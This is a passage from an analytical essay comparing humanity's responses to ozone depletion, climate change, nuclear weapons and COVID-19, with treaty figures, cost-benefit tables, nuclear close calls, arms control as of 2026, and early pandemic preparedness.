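The response deserves most of the credit for this outcome, because no natural process was about to remove the danger. The EPA projected that the ozone layer would shrink by half by 2100 without controls, compared with 1.2% under the treaty. How much the treaty itself achieved is less clear, because many countries cut their CFCs before it took effect and by more than it required, though the negotiations may have encouraged them to. American action alone would have made little difference in the long run, leaving a 49% loss in 2100, because other countries' use was growing.

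### From Rio to Antalya

Governments began work on climate change at about the same time as on the ozone layer. In 1992 more than 180 countries signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change in Rio de Janeiro, which aims to prevent "dangerous" interference with the climate. At the insistence of the United States, it set no numerical limits on emissions. The parties agreed in 1995 to negotiate limits for industrialized countries. In 1997 the US Senate resolved, by 95 votes to 0, that the country should reject any limits that would hurt its economy or that did not also bind developing countries.

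The Kyoto Protocol, finished that December, failed the Senate's test. It required industrialized countries to cut their emissions to about 5% below the 1990 level for the period 2008 to 2012. It set no targets for China, India and other developing countries, and no trade sanctions for countries that missed theirs. The Clinton administration signed the treaty but never asked the Senate to ratify it, and President Bush rejected it in 2001.

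Many of the countries that did accept targets gave up very little. Russia promised to stay at its 1990 level when its emissions had already fallen to 70% of that. Germany promised an 8% cut when reunification and the decline of East German industry had already reduced its emissions by 10%. Other countries missed their targets by a wide margin. By 2003, for example, Canada's emissions were 24% above the 1990 level, against a target of 6% below. The industrialized countries as a group had cut their emissions by 5.9%, but hardly any of that was a response to climate change. The reductions came mainly from Central and Eastern Europe, where economies had collapsed.

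Under the Paris Agreement of 2015, by contrast, each country writes its own pledge, and the countries together aim to keep warming well below 2°C above pre-industrial levels, and at 1.5°C if possible. Every year the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) estimates how far the pledges and actual policies fall short of this goal. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025, Key Messages* (2025) contains its projections from 2024 and 2025. The Brazilian news site Último Segundo reports the October 2026 projections in *Emissões devem cair 18% até 2030 para frear aquecimento, diz ONU* (2026).

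| Year of UNEP's report | Warming by 2100 under current policies | Warming by 2100 if countries keep their pledges |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 3.1°C | 2.5–2.8°C |
| 2025 | 2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C |
| 2026 | 2.8°C | 2.6–2.7°C |

Not all of these changes reflect what governments did. A new method of calculation accounts for a third of the improvement in 2025, according to Inside Climate News' *New UN Report Warns of Lagging Climate Action*. The outlook under the pledges then worsened in 2026. In Daily Sabah's *UN warns world on course for 2.6 C warming this century*, a co-author of the report attributes this to America's withdrawal from the Paris Agreement and to upward revisions of past emissions. Changes in US policy alone may add 0.1 to 0.2°C.

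Over a longer period, though, there is good evidence that people are trying harder. Inside Climate News reports that before Paris, scientists warned of as much as 5°C of warming. Emissions grew by an average of 1.7% a year from 1990 to 2015 and have grown by 0.8% a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026). According to UNEP's summary, reproduced in the Desdemona Despair blog post *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), solar and wind power have spread faster since Paris than even the most optimistic forecasts, fossil fuels have grown more slowly than forecasters predicted ten years ago, and climate policies have measurably reduced emissions. These forecasting errors are only weak evidence for Schubert's sleepwalk bias, because underestimating the technology would also produce errors in this direction.

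This effort still falls well short of what governments said they wanted. The world emitted the equivalent of 58.4 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2025, about as much as the year before, and has warmed by roughly 1.4°C. UNEP has given up on keeping warming to 1.5°C with little or no overshoot. On the best path it now considers possible, warming peaks at 1.7 to 1.8°C around the middle of the century, with about a 50% chance of returning to 1.5°C by 2100. Emissions would have to fall 45% below their 2025 level by 2035. The path also requires removing about 320 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air this century, according to Mail & Guardian's *UN warns world will exceed 1.5°C global warming target* (2026), and nobody knows whether that can be done on such a scale. Countries' pledges, if they keep them all, would cut emissions by 11 to 15% from 2025 to 2035. Even if countries also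 met their longer-term net-zero targets, warming would reach about 2.1°C.

The calculated gap between countries' pledges and their policies narrowed in 2026, largely because UNEP had replaced the American pledge in its calculations with American policies, so most of the narrowing does not reflect progress.

Governments have also promised poorer countries more help than they have paid for. In 2025 they committed to triple adaptation finance by 2035. This money helps countries cope with floods, droughts and heat. A year later they could not agree on the baseline amount to be tripled, according to Mail & Guardian's *COP31 collapses without climate deal as fossil fuel and finance divisions deepen* (2026). Their new pledges to the Adaptation Fund came to about $50 million, according to Down To Earth's *Fractured outcome at COP31 as rich nations block progress on key issues* (2026). The fund's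 target for 2026 to 2029 is at least $1.2 billion, or $300 million a year. A separate fund for countries that have suffered climate disasters has received requests for about $2.8 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. These funds hold only a small part of the money spent on climate change, most of which pays for energy projects, but they are the nearest equivalent of the fund that helped bring poorer countries into the Montreal Protocol.

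These disagreements took place at COP31, the annual UN climate conference, held in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. It ran two days over schedule and ended without an overall agreement. According to Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026), the EU, Britain and several vulnerable countries rejected the hosts' final text, which did not clearly call for curbing fossil fuels. Three years earlier, in Dubai, governments had agreed to move away from fossil fuels. Sources close to the hosts told Hürriyet Daily News instead that Saudi Arabia had accepted a mention of fossil fuels and the EU had then objected to provisions on trade. The conference did adopt decisions on 36 narrower items, and outside the formal talks around 80 countries endorsed a target for replacing other energy use with electricity.

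### Why the treaties fared so differently

Sunstein thinks the explanation lies mostly in two sets of numbers. The Montreal Protocol figures are the EPA's, in billions of 1985 dollars. He compiled the Kyoto figures from the work of the economists William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Effect on the United States | Montreal, with everyone taking part | Montreal's cuts by the US alone | Kyoto, with everyone taking part | Kyoto's cuts by the US alone |
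|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits | 3,575 | 1,373 | 12 | 0 |
| Costs | 21 | 21 | 325 | 325 |
| Net benefits | 3,554 | 1,352 | −313 | −325 |

The United States could expect to get back about $170 for each dollar it spent under the Montreal Protocol, and about four cents for each dollar under Kyoto. Nordhaus and Boyer expected Kyoto to lower the temperature in 2100 by only 0.03°C, because it left out the countries whose emissions were growing fastest and required modest cuts from the rest.

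On these figures, neither treaty put the United States in a prisoner's dilemma. Protecting the ozone layer was worth the money even if no other country helped, because the United States was both a major source of the pollution and one of its main victims. Kyoto would have cost Americans more than it gained them even if every other member complied. The two largest emitters of carbon dioxide, the United States and China, seemed likely to lose little from climate change. Nordhaus and Boyer estimated that 2.5°C of warming would cost India 4.9% of its GDP and Africa 3.9%, but the United States only 0.45% and China 0.22%, and they expected Russia to gain.

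This account explains why the United States led on ozone and resisted on climate, while Britain did the opposite. On ozone, the British government was protecting a large exporter, and on climate it accepted a target that was already more than half met. Party politics can't explain the American reversal, since Reagan, a Republican not known as an environmentalist, signed the Montreal Protocol, and the Senate voted unanimously against Kyoto's approach under a Democratic president.

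Sunstein acknowledges that a country that cared about everyone equally could have made the same two choices, because by the estimates of the time, Montreal was good for both the United States and the world, and Kyoto was bad for both. He answers that American officials worked out the costs and benefits for Americans. That is a fair point, but we can't infer from these two cases what the United States would do if its own interests conflicted with the world's.

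The figures are less comparable than they look in the table. The EPA counted skin cancers as far ahead as 2165 and used a low discount rate, which gives a lot of weight to distant benefits. A rough estimate that Sunstein assembled for the whole world, covering 1987 to 2060, puts the benefits at about $1.1 trillion, less than a third of what the EPA found for the United States alone. Estimates of the harm from climate change would also rise sharply with a lower discount rate. Some of the gap between the two treaties therefore comes from how the benefits were calculated. Magraw (2008), replying to Sunstein, argues that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change at all. The estimates do change enormously with the assumptions. Nordhaus and Boyer, for example, put the American loss from catastrophic warming at 22% of GDP. But Sunstein is explaining what officials did,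 and his explanation requires only that they believed Kyoto would cost a lot and achieve little.

A more serious problem is that the costs resulted partly from earlier choices. When the United States banned CFC aerosols in 1978, American manufacturers gained a reason to look for substitutes and had less to lose from a treaty. By 1986 they could expect to profit from one. If the government had waited for a favorable cost-benefit study before acting, it might never have received one. Luck also played a part, since companies developed substitutes faster and more cheaply than expected, and the chemistry could have been less favorable.

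Climate change also has far more sources than ozone depletion. A small number of chemical companies made CFCs, and two of them had great influence over their governments' positions. Greenhouse gases come from power stations, cars, farms, steelworks and forest clearing. Magraw thinks Sunstein underestimates this difference, and The Foreign Service Journal (2010) likewise says that dealing with global warming will affect "virtually every aspect of economic activity". Enforcement matters too. Scott Barrett puts more weight than Sunstein does on the Montreal Protocol's way of punishing defectors, which Kyoto lacked.

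All these objections concern why one problem was cheap to solve and the other expensive, so they mostly add to Sunstein's account. But they make the Montreal Protocol a less encouraging precedent. Averting a new danger would require a favorable ratio of benefits to costs, someone to act before that ratio was known, and a substitute that turned up in time.

### Importance and difficulty

Humanity responded better to ozone depletion than to climate change, which now looks like by far the larger danger. In the 1990s the ranking was less clear, at least in Washington. One influential estimate, again from Nordhaus and Boyer, put the worldwide cost of climate change at about $4 trillion, and the EPA had valued ozone protection at nearly that much for Americans alone. The United States therefore did put more effort into the more important problem, if importance means the expected loss to the country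 that is deciding. If it means the loss to everyone, this pair counts against the claim, because the people with most to lose from climate change, in India and Africa, had little control over the emissions. Skin cancer mainly threatens light-skinned people, many of whom lived in the countries that were using the most CFCs.

Public concern was even less proportionate to the danger. In 2006, when CFC emissions had nearly ended, Americans ranked climate change ninth among environmental problems, well below damage to the ozone layer. Sunstein suggests that people can more easily picture a hole in a protective shield, and a cancer they associate with sunbathing, than a gradual change in the weather.

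Higher stakes did not improve the reasoning either. On ozone, Congress acted on a plausible theory without waiting for proof, scientific panels settled the main factual disputes, and governments tightened the treaty three years after signing it. European governments accepted the evidence, though slowly. On climate, scientists have done far more research, but governments have used it less well. Climate change was the harder problem, yet the Kyoto treaty was worse designed and credited countries for emissions cuts caused by economic collapse. Few of the negotiators were incompetent, and many of Kyoto's faults were concessions that got countries to sign. The Foreign Service Journal blames the American failure on an attempt to create domestic policy through an international negotiation, which it says seldom works. Governments have since agreed at one conference to abandon fossil fuels and failed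 to repeat the commitment at another.

Whether the response to climate change has been adequate depends on which harm is considered. It has not been enough to meet the goals governments set in Paris. In 2014 the MIRI essay quoted the political scientist David Victor, who thought that stopping at 2°C would take actions "so heroic that we're not going to see them on this planet". Twelve years later, warming is projected to slightly exceed 2°C even if every country keeps every promise. The response does seem to have made the worst outcomes less likely, and a world that warms by 2.8°C is much better off than one that warms by 5°C. The ozone response was adequate by a stricter standard, since it prevented nearly all of the projected loss, though it came too late to prevent the Antarctic hole.

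The world has almost certainly spent far more on climate change than on ozone. The estimated global cost of the Montreal Protocol through 2060 was $235 billion, less than the cost of the solar and wind farms that countries have built since the Paris Agreement. Climate change, the harder problem, has therefore received more effort in absolute terms, but it also needed far more, and the increase in effort has not kept up with the need.

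Within each case, people did the most when the problem became easier to solve. American consumers gave up spray cans first because they hardly missed them. DuPont supported limits once it had made progress on substitutes, Imperial Chemical Industries followed when it saw a market for them, and the treaty moved from a 50% cut to a complete phase-out. Solar and wind power also spread fastest after they became cheap. The model of ten self-interested states predicts this pattern, because in it states make less effort when each unit of effort costs more. But the model leaves out that early effort can lower later costs. The aerosol ban did this by giving manufacturers a reason to look for substitutes eight years before they supported a treaty.

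## Nuclear weapons

Ozone loss and climate change build up over decades, but a nuclear war could begin minutes after a false alarm. Both sides of the argument about humanity's competence cite nuclear weapons. No country has used one in war in the 81 years since the United States bombed Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945, which looks like a success. But people have come close to using them by mistake, as Alice points out in Westover's dialogue.

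Leaders took the danger seriously, though they disagreed about how likely war was. In October 1962 the United States discovered that the Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles in Cuba. President Kennedy afterwards put the chance that the crisis would end in war at between one in three and even. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, who had sat in the same meetings, thought it was at most one in a hundred.

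### Two close calls

During the Cuban crisis, the US Navy blockaded the island and hunted Soviet submarines. On October 27, American destroyers found one of them, the B-59, and dropped small practice charges to make it surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The US had described this signal to the Soviet government a few days earlier, but the submarine officers later said that nobody had passed the message on to them.

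Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled that the crew had lost contact with Moscow, the air was hot and foul, and the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have started. In Orlov's account, Savitsky ordered his men to ready the nuclear torpedo. Vasili Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be on that submarine, helped calm him down, and the B-59 surfaced among the destroyers.

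Some other Soviet officers doubted Orlov's story. Arkhipov placed the worst moment after the submarine surfaced, when American planes flew low and fired past it. He thought the captain could easily have taken this for an attack, dived and fired back. The historian Svetlana Savranskaya found that the officers' testimony also conflicts on the rules for using the torpedo. The formal orders required Moscow's permission, but some officers remembered looser spoken instructions. The torpedo apparently had no lock to stop a crew from firing it without permission.

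The second close call came on September 26, 1983, at a Soviet early-warning center near Moscow. A satellite signaled that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. Relations were already tense because Soviet forces had shot down a Korean airliner that month, killing almost 300 people. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, had only minutes to judge the alert. Checks found the satellite to be working properly, and procedure required him to report an attack, according to an account that Westover quotes in *People will try to make ASI*. Petrov told his commanders it was a false alarm before he knew this was true. He relied partly on instinct and partly on the reasoning that the United States was unlikely to start a war with five missiles. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflecting off clouds had set off the alarm.

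Petrov could not have launched anything himself. His superiors would still have had to believe the alert. They could have waited a few minutes for ground radar, which found no missiles, but nobody knows whether they would have.

Governments created much of the danger in both cases. Moscow sent nuclear torpedoes to sea without a physical lock, the warning about practice charges got lost, and the Soviet military relied on a satellite system that mistook sunlight for missiles. Institutions also provided some protection, including the rule requiring Moscow's permission to fire the torpedoes, the second set of sensors and the practice of having a person judge each alert. Arkhipov used his influence to support the rule, while Petrov ignored his instructions. Petrov later said that his colleagues, who had purely military training, would have reported an attack.

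Neither event could serve as a warning shot at the time, because hardly anyone knew about it. The public learned of Petrov's decision only in the 1990s, and of Orlov's story in 2002.

### The deliberate response

Governments did respond to the dangers they could see. In 1962, messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, took hours to arrive. The following June the two countries agreed to set up a hotline between their capitals. In August 1963 they and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, though underground testing continued. The crisis helped to produce the ban, but negotiations had begun in 1958, when people were already worried about radioactive fallout.

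Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire any, and those that had them promised to negotiate toward disarmament. Kennedy had warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine countries have them today. His warning may be an example of Schubert's sleepwalk bias, since the number never got that high, and governments worked hard to keep it down.

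A series of agreements between Washington and Moscow then limited the largest arsenals. Several treaties later lapsed or never took effect, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026).

| Agreement | Signed | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| SALT I, first limits on long-range missiles | 1972 | Expired; later agreements followed |
| INF Treaty, ban on land-based medium-range missiles | 1987 | Ended in 2019 |
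| START I, cuts in long-range weapons | 1991 | In force until 2009 |
| START II, further cuts | 1993 | Never implemented |
| SORT, cuts with weaker monitoring | 2002 | In force until 2011 |
| New START, limits with inspections | 2010 | Expired in February 2026 |

Engineers also modified the weapons. In June 1962, before the Cuban crisis, Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, so that nobody could use them without a code. Accidents prompted other changes. In 1961 a B-52 bomber broke up over North Carolina and dropped two hydrogen bombs, one of which completed most of the steps toward detonation. After bomber crashes scattered plutonium in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968, the US Air Force stopped keeping nuclear-armed bombers in the air around the clock.

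None of this stopped the arms race. The world's stockpile more than doubled between the Cuban crisis and 1986, when it peaked at about 70,300 warheads. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2025) report in *Status of World Nuclear Forces*, a regularly updated count by the Federation of American Scientists, that it had fallen by 83%, to about 12,187, by the beginning of 2026. They note that officials often credit recent arms control for this decline, although most of it happened in the 1990s.

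The timing of nuclear disarmament fits poorly with the claim that humanity responds to dangers in proportion to their size. Governments made their largest cuts after the Cold War had ended and the danger of war between the two largest nuclear powers had fallen. START I contributed to these cuts, but George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev also withdrew thousands of short-range weapons in 1991 without a treaty. As with CFCs, people did the most once action had become easier. Disarmament requires mutual restraint, so each side has to trust the other or be able to check what it is doing. Both trust and verification were much more feasible in 1991 than in 1962.

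### What the money bought

Governments have spent far more on nuclear weapons than on agreements to control them. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, an advocacy group, estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on their arsenals in 2024. The US Congressional Budget Office expects American nuclear forces to cost $946 billion from 2025 to 2034, or about $95 billion a year. The main American nonproliferation program, which secures nuclear material and develops ways to detect secret tests, receives about $2.5 billion a year.

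This comparison exaggerates the imbalance. The weapons budget also pays for locks on the weapons, reliable communications and submarines that can survive an attack, which give leaders less reason to fire on a doubtful warning. Supporters of deterrence also believe that the weapons prevent war by making it suicidal. If they are right, much of the $95 billion reduces risk, but if they are wrong, a good part of it increases the danger.

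A government that fears a rival may rationally respond in proportion to that fear by building more weapons. The rival then has more to fear and does the same. Humanity can therefore put enormous effort into responding to a danger without reducing it, so spending alone does not show whether the response was proportional in any useful sense.

### Arms control in 2026

New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear forces, expired on February 5, 2026. It had limited each country to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads on no more than 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of COVID-19 and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). President Putin offered to observe the limits for another year if the United States did too. President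 Trump ignored the offer and said he wanted a new treaty that included China.

American officials had reasons other than indifference. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's senior arms control official, argued that a treaty with Russia alone made little sense while China was expanding its arsenal and Russia had many short-range weapons that New START did not cover. But in *No limits, no inspections* (2026), Lynn Rusten, a former American arms control official, told Fox News that "we did lose something." The treaty had at least given both sides a foundation to build on.

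China has about 620 warheads and is expanding its arsenal faster than any other country, according to *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's summary of its yearbook. Even if China passes 1,000 warheads by 2030, it will have only about a quarter as many usable warheads as either Russia or the United States has now. China wants those two countries to make deep cuts first. India and China made a similar argument about CFCs, but richer countries could pay them to join that agreement. Money alone probably wouldn't persuade China to accept a permanently smaller arsenal.

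Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, China, on November 19, 2026. In a joint declaration, they pledged to hold "a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks" and to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons, but set no limits on arsenals (Xinhua, *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace*, 2026). They also reaffirmed that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Ronald Reagan used those words in 1984 and repeated them with the Soviet Union in 1985 (Ozimek, *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, 2026). A treaty eliminating a whole class of missiles followed in 1987. After the Shenzhen meeting, the Kremlin aide Yuri Ushakov said that diplomats would continue the work, but that the three countries had not yet scheduled any consultations (Life.ru, *Ушаков*).

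The United States and Russia still carry out several risk-reduction measures from the Cold War, including advance notice of missile launches, as the European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* explains. Both have centers that exchange messages around the clock. On September 11, 2001, the United States used this channel to assure Moscow that its heightened alert was not aimed at Russia. China has far fewer such arrangements, though it voluntarily gave notice of its missile tests in the Pacific in 2024 and 2026. In November 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative led a group of former American officials to Beijing for unofficial talks on preventing accidental, mistaken or unauthorized use of nuclear weapons.

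Nuclear testing has not clearly resumed. Trump ordered new tests in October 2025, but a year later his administration had not made clear whether these would include nuclear explosions, according to Türkiye Gazetesi's *ABD'den nükleer test hamlesi! Yerin 300 metre altında patlattılar*. The agency that maintains American warheads announced that the large underground blast in Nevada on September 30, 2026, used chemical explosives (NNSA, 2026). The United States wanted to learn how to detect nuclear tests conducted in large cavities, which muffle the shock waves. *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that American officials accuse China of secretly conducting such tests. The last announced nuclear test was North Korea's in 2017.

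The treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature in 1996 but has never entered into force. The United States signed it but did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Experts who spoke to Losey (2025, *Experts*) expected that if the United States resumed full tests, other countries would follow, and that testing would help those countries catch up with what Americans already know.

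The world's total number of warheads is now falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling retired weapons. The number available for use rose in 2025 for the ninth year in a row, according to Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026). *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026) estimates that it reached about 9,745, roughly 130 more than a year earlier. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of these were on high alert. In May 2026, the third Non-Proliferation Treaty review conference in a row ended without an agreed outcome.

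Analysts at SIPRI think the risk of miscalculation is rising. *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (Perry World House, University of Pennsylvania, 2026) describes nuclear-armed states as responding with more deterrence and less cooperation. France is enlarging its arsenal, for example, and the United States is building a missile defense system that SIPRI says may cost $1.2 trillion.

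Efforts to reduce the risk have therefore followed visible scares and good relations between the superpowers more closely than they have followed the danger. The hotline and the first test ban came within a year of the Cuban crisis, but arsenals kept growing for more than two decades. Fear of war rose again in the early 1980s, mass protests followed, and Reagan and Gorbachev then agreed to large cuts. Public concern faded after the Cold War, as Toby Ord noted, while thousands of warheads remained. Kennedy's order for locks on the weapons is a partial exception because it came before the worst crisis. Another is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which has lasted more than half a century.

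### Competence or luck

People who credit competence for the absence of nuclear war can also cite how leaders have handled crises. In 1962 Kennedy resisted advice to bomb Cuba, and he and Khrushchev agreed to remove the Soviet missiles from Cuba and, secretly, American missiles from Turkey. Kennedy had learned from the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961 to ask for more dissenting advice. His handling of the crisis is some of the best evidence that higher stakes can improve reasoning. During a brief conflict with Pakistan in May 2025, India struck bases that probably have nuclear roles, but SIPRI reports that both sides took steps to avoid escalation.

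Bruno Tertrais, a French analyst, argued in 2017 that many famous close calls were less close than people think. On his view, catching a false alarm shows that the safeguards work. The 1983 alert would have had to pass several more stages to cause a war, and the B-59 did surface. Deterrence may also have made the people involved look harder for a reason not to fire.

Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, said that luck had prevented nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. When Kennedy's advisers discussed invading Cuba, they did not know that Soviet forces there had roughly a hundred short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy made a good decision without knowing about these weapons, but a president who followed his generals' advice to invade might have started a nuclear war without expecting one.

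The political scientist Scott Sagan gave this reading a more systematic basis in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). He found that safeguards in a complicated organization can cause accidents. During the Cuban crisis, a guard at an air base in Minnesota mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and raised a sabotage alarm. At a base in Wisconsin, faulty wiring set off the wrong alarm and sent pilots running to nuclear-armed interceptors, which an officer stopped before takeoff.

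Sagan's argument is stronger than a list of lucky escapes because it explains why competent people may keep causing accidents. But it doesn't give the probability that an accident will lead to war. The two readings can also both be partly right, since good institutions can make dangerous moments rarer while how those moments end can still depend on chance.

The disagreement depends largely on how likely each close call was to lead to nuclear war, which nobody can observe. If each of the roughly 20 close calls in the timeline that Westover cites had an independent 1% chance of doing so, humanity had an 82% chance of getting through all of them. At 5% each, that chance was 36%, and at 10% it was 12%. The absence of nuclear war is consistent with both a 1% risk, which would suggest that the safeguards worked, and a 10% risk, which would suggest that humanity was lucky.

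Published estimates of the annual risk vary just as widely. Martin Hellman, a mathematician and engineer, estimated in 2008 that the annual chance of a crisis like the one in Cuba leading to full-scale war was between 0.02% and 0.5%. In 2019, the researcher Luisa Rodriguez averaged several estimates and got about 1.1% a year for any nuclear war and 0.38% for one between the United States and Russia. In a 2024 study by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 5% chance that nuclear weapons would kill more than ten million people by 2045. Superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-term questions, gave a median of 1%. Those answers come to about 0.24% and 0.05% a year if the risk is spread evenly over the period. The estimates differ partly because they concern different events.

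The historical record can rule out only the highest estimates of the annual probability of nuclear war. If that probability had been a constant p since 1945, the chance of 81 years without nuclear war would be (1 − p)^81.

| Annual probability of nuclear war | Chance of none in 81 years |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 67% |
| 1% | 44% |
| 3% | 8% |
| 5% | 2% |

A person who began by thinking the annual risk of full-scale nuclear war was equally likely to be 0.1% or 1% should now favor the lower figure by only about two to one. Even that ratio may overstate the case for the lower figure, since such a war might have left nobody to do the calculation. The difference matters a great deal, because over the next century a 0.1% annual risk adds up to about 10%, and a 1% annual risk to about 63%.

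## COVID-19

The COVID-19 pandemic killed at least 20 million people and cost the world economy more than $10 trillion, according to Hindustan Times' *WHO chief seeks early adoption of pathogen access system* (2026). Experts had predicted such a pandemic for years. Governments did little to prepare, made basic mistakes in the first months, and then spent trillions of dollars and helped produce vaccines faster than ever before. It is therefore easier here than in the earlier cases to distinguish how much effort people made from how well they reasoned.

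### Warnings and preparations

In 2016 a commission organized by the US National Academy of Medicine estimated that pandemics would cost the world an average of about $60 billion a year. It recommended spending an extra $4.5 billion a year to prevent and prepare for them, but governments did not provide the money. In September 2019 the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, set up by the World Health Organization and the World Bank, warned that a fast-moving respiratory disease could kill 50 to 80 million people. American health officials rehearsed for such a disease that year in an exercise called Crimson Contagion. The simulated disease, a new flu from China, killed 586,000 Americans, and the agencies taking part were unsure who was in charge.

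Meanwhile, preparedness budgets had shrunk. The main federal grant that helps American states prepare for health emergencies fell from about $940 million in 2002, just after the anthrax attacks, to $675 million in 2019, even before adjusting for inflation. The government used up much of its stockpile of masks in the 2009 flu pandemic and never fully replaced them. In March 2020 it had about 1% of the masks officials thought a severe pandemic would require.

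SARS, an earlier coronavirus that killed almost 800 people in 2002–04, could have served as a warning shot. But hardly anyone outside epidemiology paid attention to it once it was over, as the Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Never again will we make Covid-19 a warning shot or a dud* (2020) notes. China's live animal markets stayed open, though even undergraduate textbooks mentioned that such a virus might return. South Korea learned more from MERS, another coronavirus, which killed 38 people there in 2015. It changed its law afterward so that laboratories could use new tests in an emergency without waiting for full approval.

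In October 2019, weeks before the first known cases, three organizations published the Global Health Security Index. It scored 195 countries out of 100 on how well they could prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average was about 40, and the United States came first with 83.5. *The Global Health Security Index is not predictive of coronavirus pandemic responses* (Abbey, Khalifa and colleagues, 2020) compared the scores of 36 mostly wealthy countries with their rankings on cases, deaths, recoveries and tests as of May 15, 2020.

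| Country | Place in the index (of 195) | Place in the pandemic ranking (of 36) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 32 |
| United Kingdom | 2 | 35 |
| Netherlands | 3 | 36 |
| Australia | 4 | 2 |
| South Korea | 9 | 3 |
| New Zealand | 35 | 1 |

This ranking is a crude test because it covers only the first months of the pandemic and uses poor recovery data, which give New Zealand a recovery rate of 124% and Britain one below 1%. But *The Global Health Security index and Joint External Evaluation score* (Haider, Yavlinsky and colleagues, 2020) also found no correlation between the index and either deaths or how quickly countries detected the disease.

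The index did better in some later studies. Goldschmidt (2022), in *The Global Health Security Index*, found that among Britain and the larger countries of the European Union, those with higher scores had higher death rates at first (a correlation of 0.52). The relationship had vanished by the end of 2020, and by July 2021 it had reversed (−0.55). Early death rates probably depended heavily on which countries the virus reached first. Well-prepared countries also count more of their cases. *Pandemic preparedness improves national-level SARS-CoV-2 infection and mortality data completeness* (2024) corrected for this and found that a 10% higher score went with 13.5% fewer infections in the first 100 days.

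Ledesma, Isaac and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of the Global Health Security Index as a predictor of COVID-19*, adjusted for unreported deaths and each population's age, and found that better-prepared countries had fewer excess deaths (deaths above the number expected in normal times). Some of the researchers worked for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, one of the organizations behind the index, according to CIDRAP's *Study finds strong link between pandemic preparedness and fewer COVID deaths*. They also used the 2021 edition of the index, which came out after the pandemic had begun, so the study wasn't a strict test of what the index could predict.

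Two other large studies found weaker support for the index. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) analyzed 177 countries up to September 2021 and found no meaningful link between preparedness scores and either infections or the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted each other and their government had fewer infections. If that link is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least the Danish level might have prevented 40% of infections. *Structural gradients in excess mortality during and after the COVID-19 pandemic* (Jang, Choi and colleagues, 2026) studied 59 countries and found that those with higher scores had fewer excess deaths in 2020 and 2021. The link mostly disappeared when rich countries and emerging economies were analyzed separately.

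The index seems to have been a fair guide to which countries were rich and well organized, but a poor guide to which of two similar countries would do better. It measured laboratories, plans and hospitals, but could not measure whether a government would use them in time or whether the public would cooperate.

### The first months

Doctors in Wuhan, China, noticed an unusual pneumonia in December 2019. Li Wenliang, an eye doctor, warned colleagues about it on December 30, and the police reprimanded him a few days later. WHO learned of the outbreak on December 31 from a notice on the Wuhan health commission's website. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in early January, but officials did not confirm that it was spreading between people until January 20. They locked down Wuhan three days later.

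WHO's expert committee was split over whether to declare an international emergency, and WHO did not declare one until a week later, on January 30. It knew of fewer than 100 cases outside China by then and no deaths, so other governments still had time to act, but most did not use it well. An independent panel that reviewed the response for WHO's members in 2021 called February 2020 a lost month.

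On February 2, the United States began barring most foreign travelers who had recently been in China, but it did not restrict travel from most of Europe until mid-March. Genetic studies later showed that most of New York's early infections came from Europe. WHO had advised against any travel restrictions. New Zealand and Taiwan closed their borders to most foreigners in March and kept the virus largely under control for more than a year, though being islands helped.

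Testing went worse. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, developed its own test and sent it to state laboratories in early February. Most of them found that it didn't work properly because one component gave false results. The emergency declaration also meant that other laboratories needed the drug regulator's permission to use their own tests, a rule the regulator relaxed only on February 29. By then the CDC had reported testing fewer than 500 people, while South Korea had tested tens of thousands. The United States had excellent laboratories and had ranked first in the world for early detection in the 2019 index.

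At the end of February the US surgeon general told people to stop buying masks, saying that masks did not protect the public but that health workers needed them. In early April the CDC advised everyone to wear a cloth mask in public. Scientists had learned in the meantime that people without symptoms could spread the virus, but officials had also let a mask shortage affect what they said about whether masks worked.

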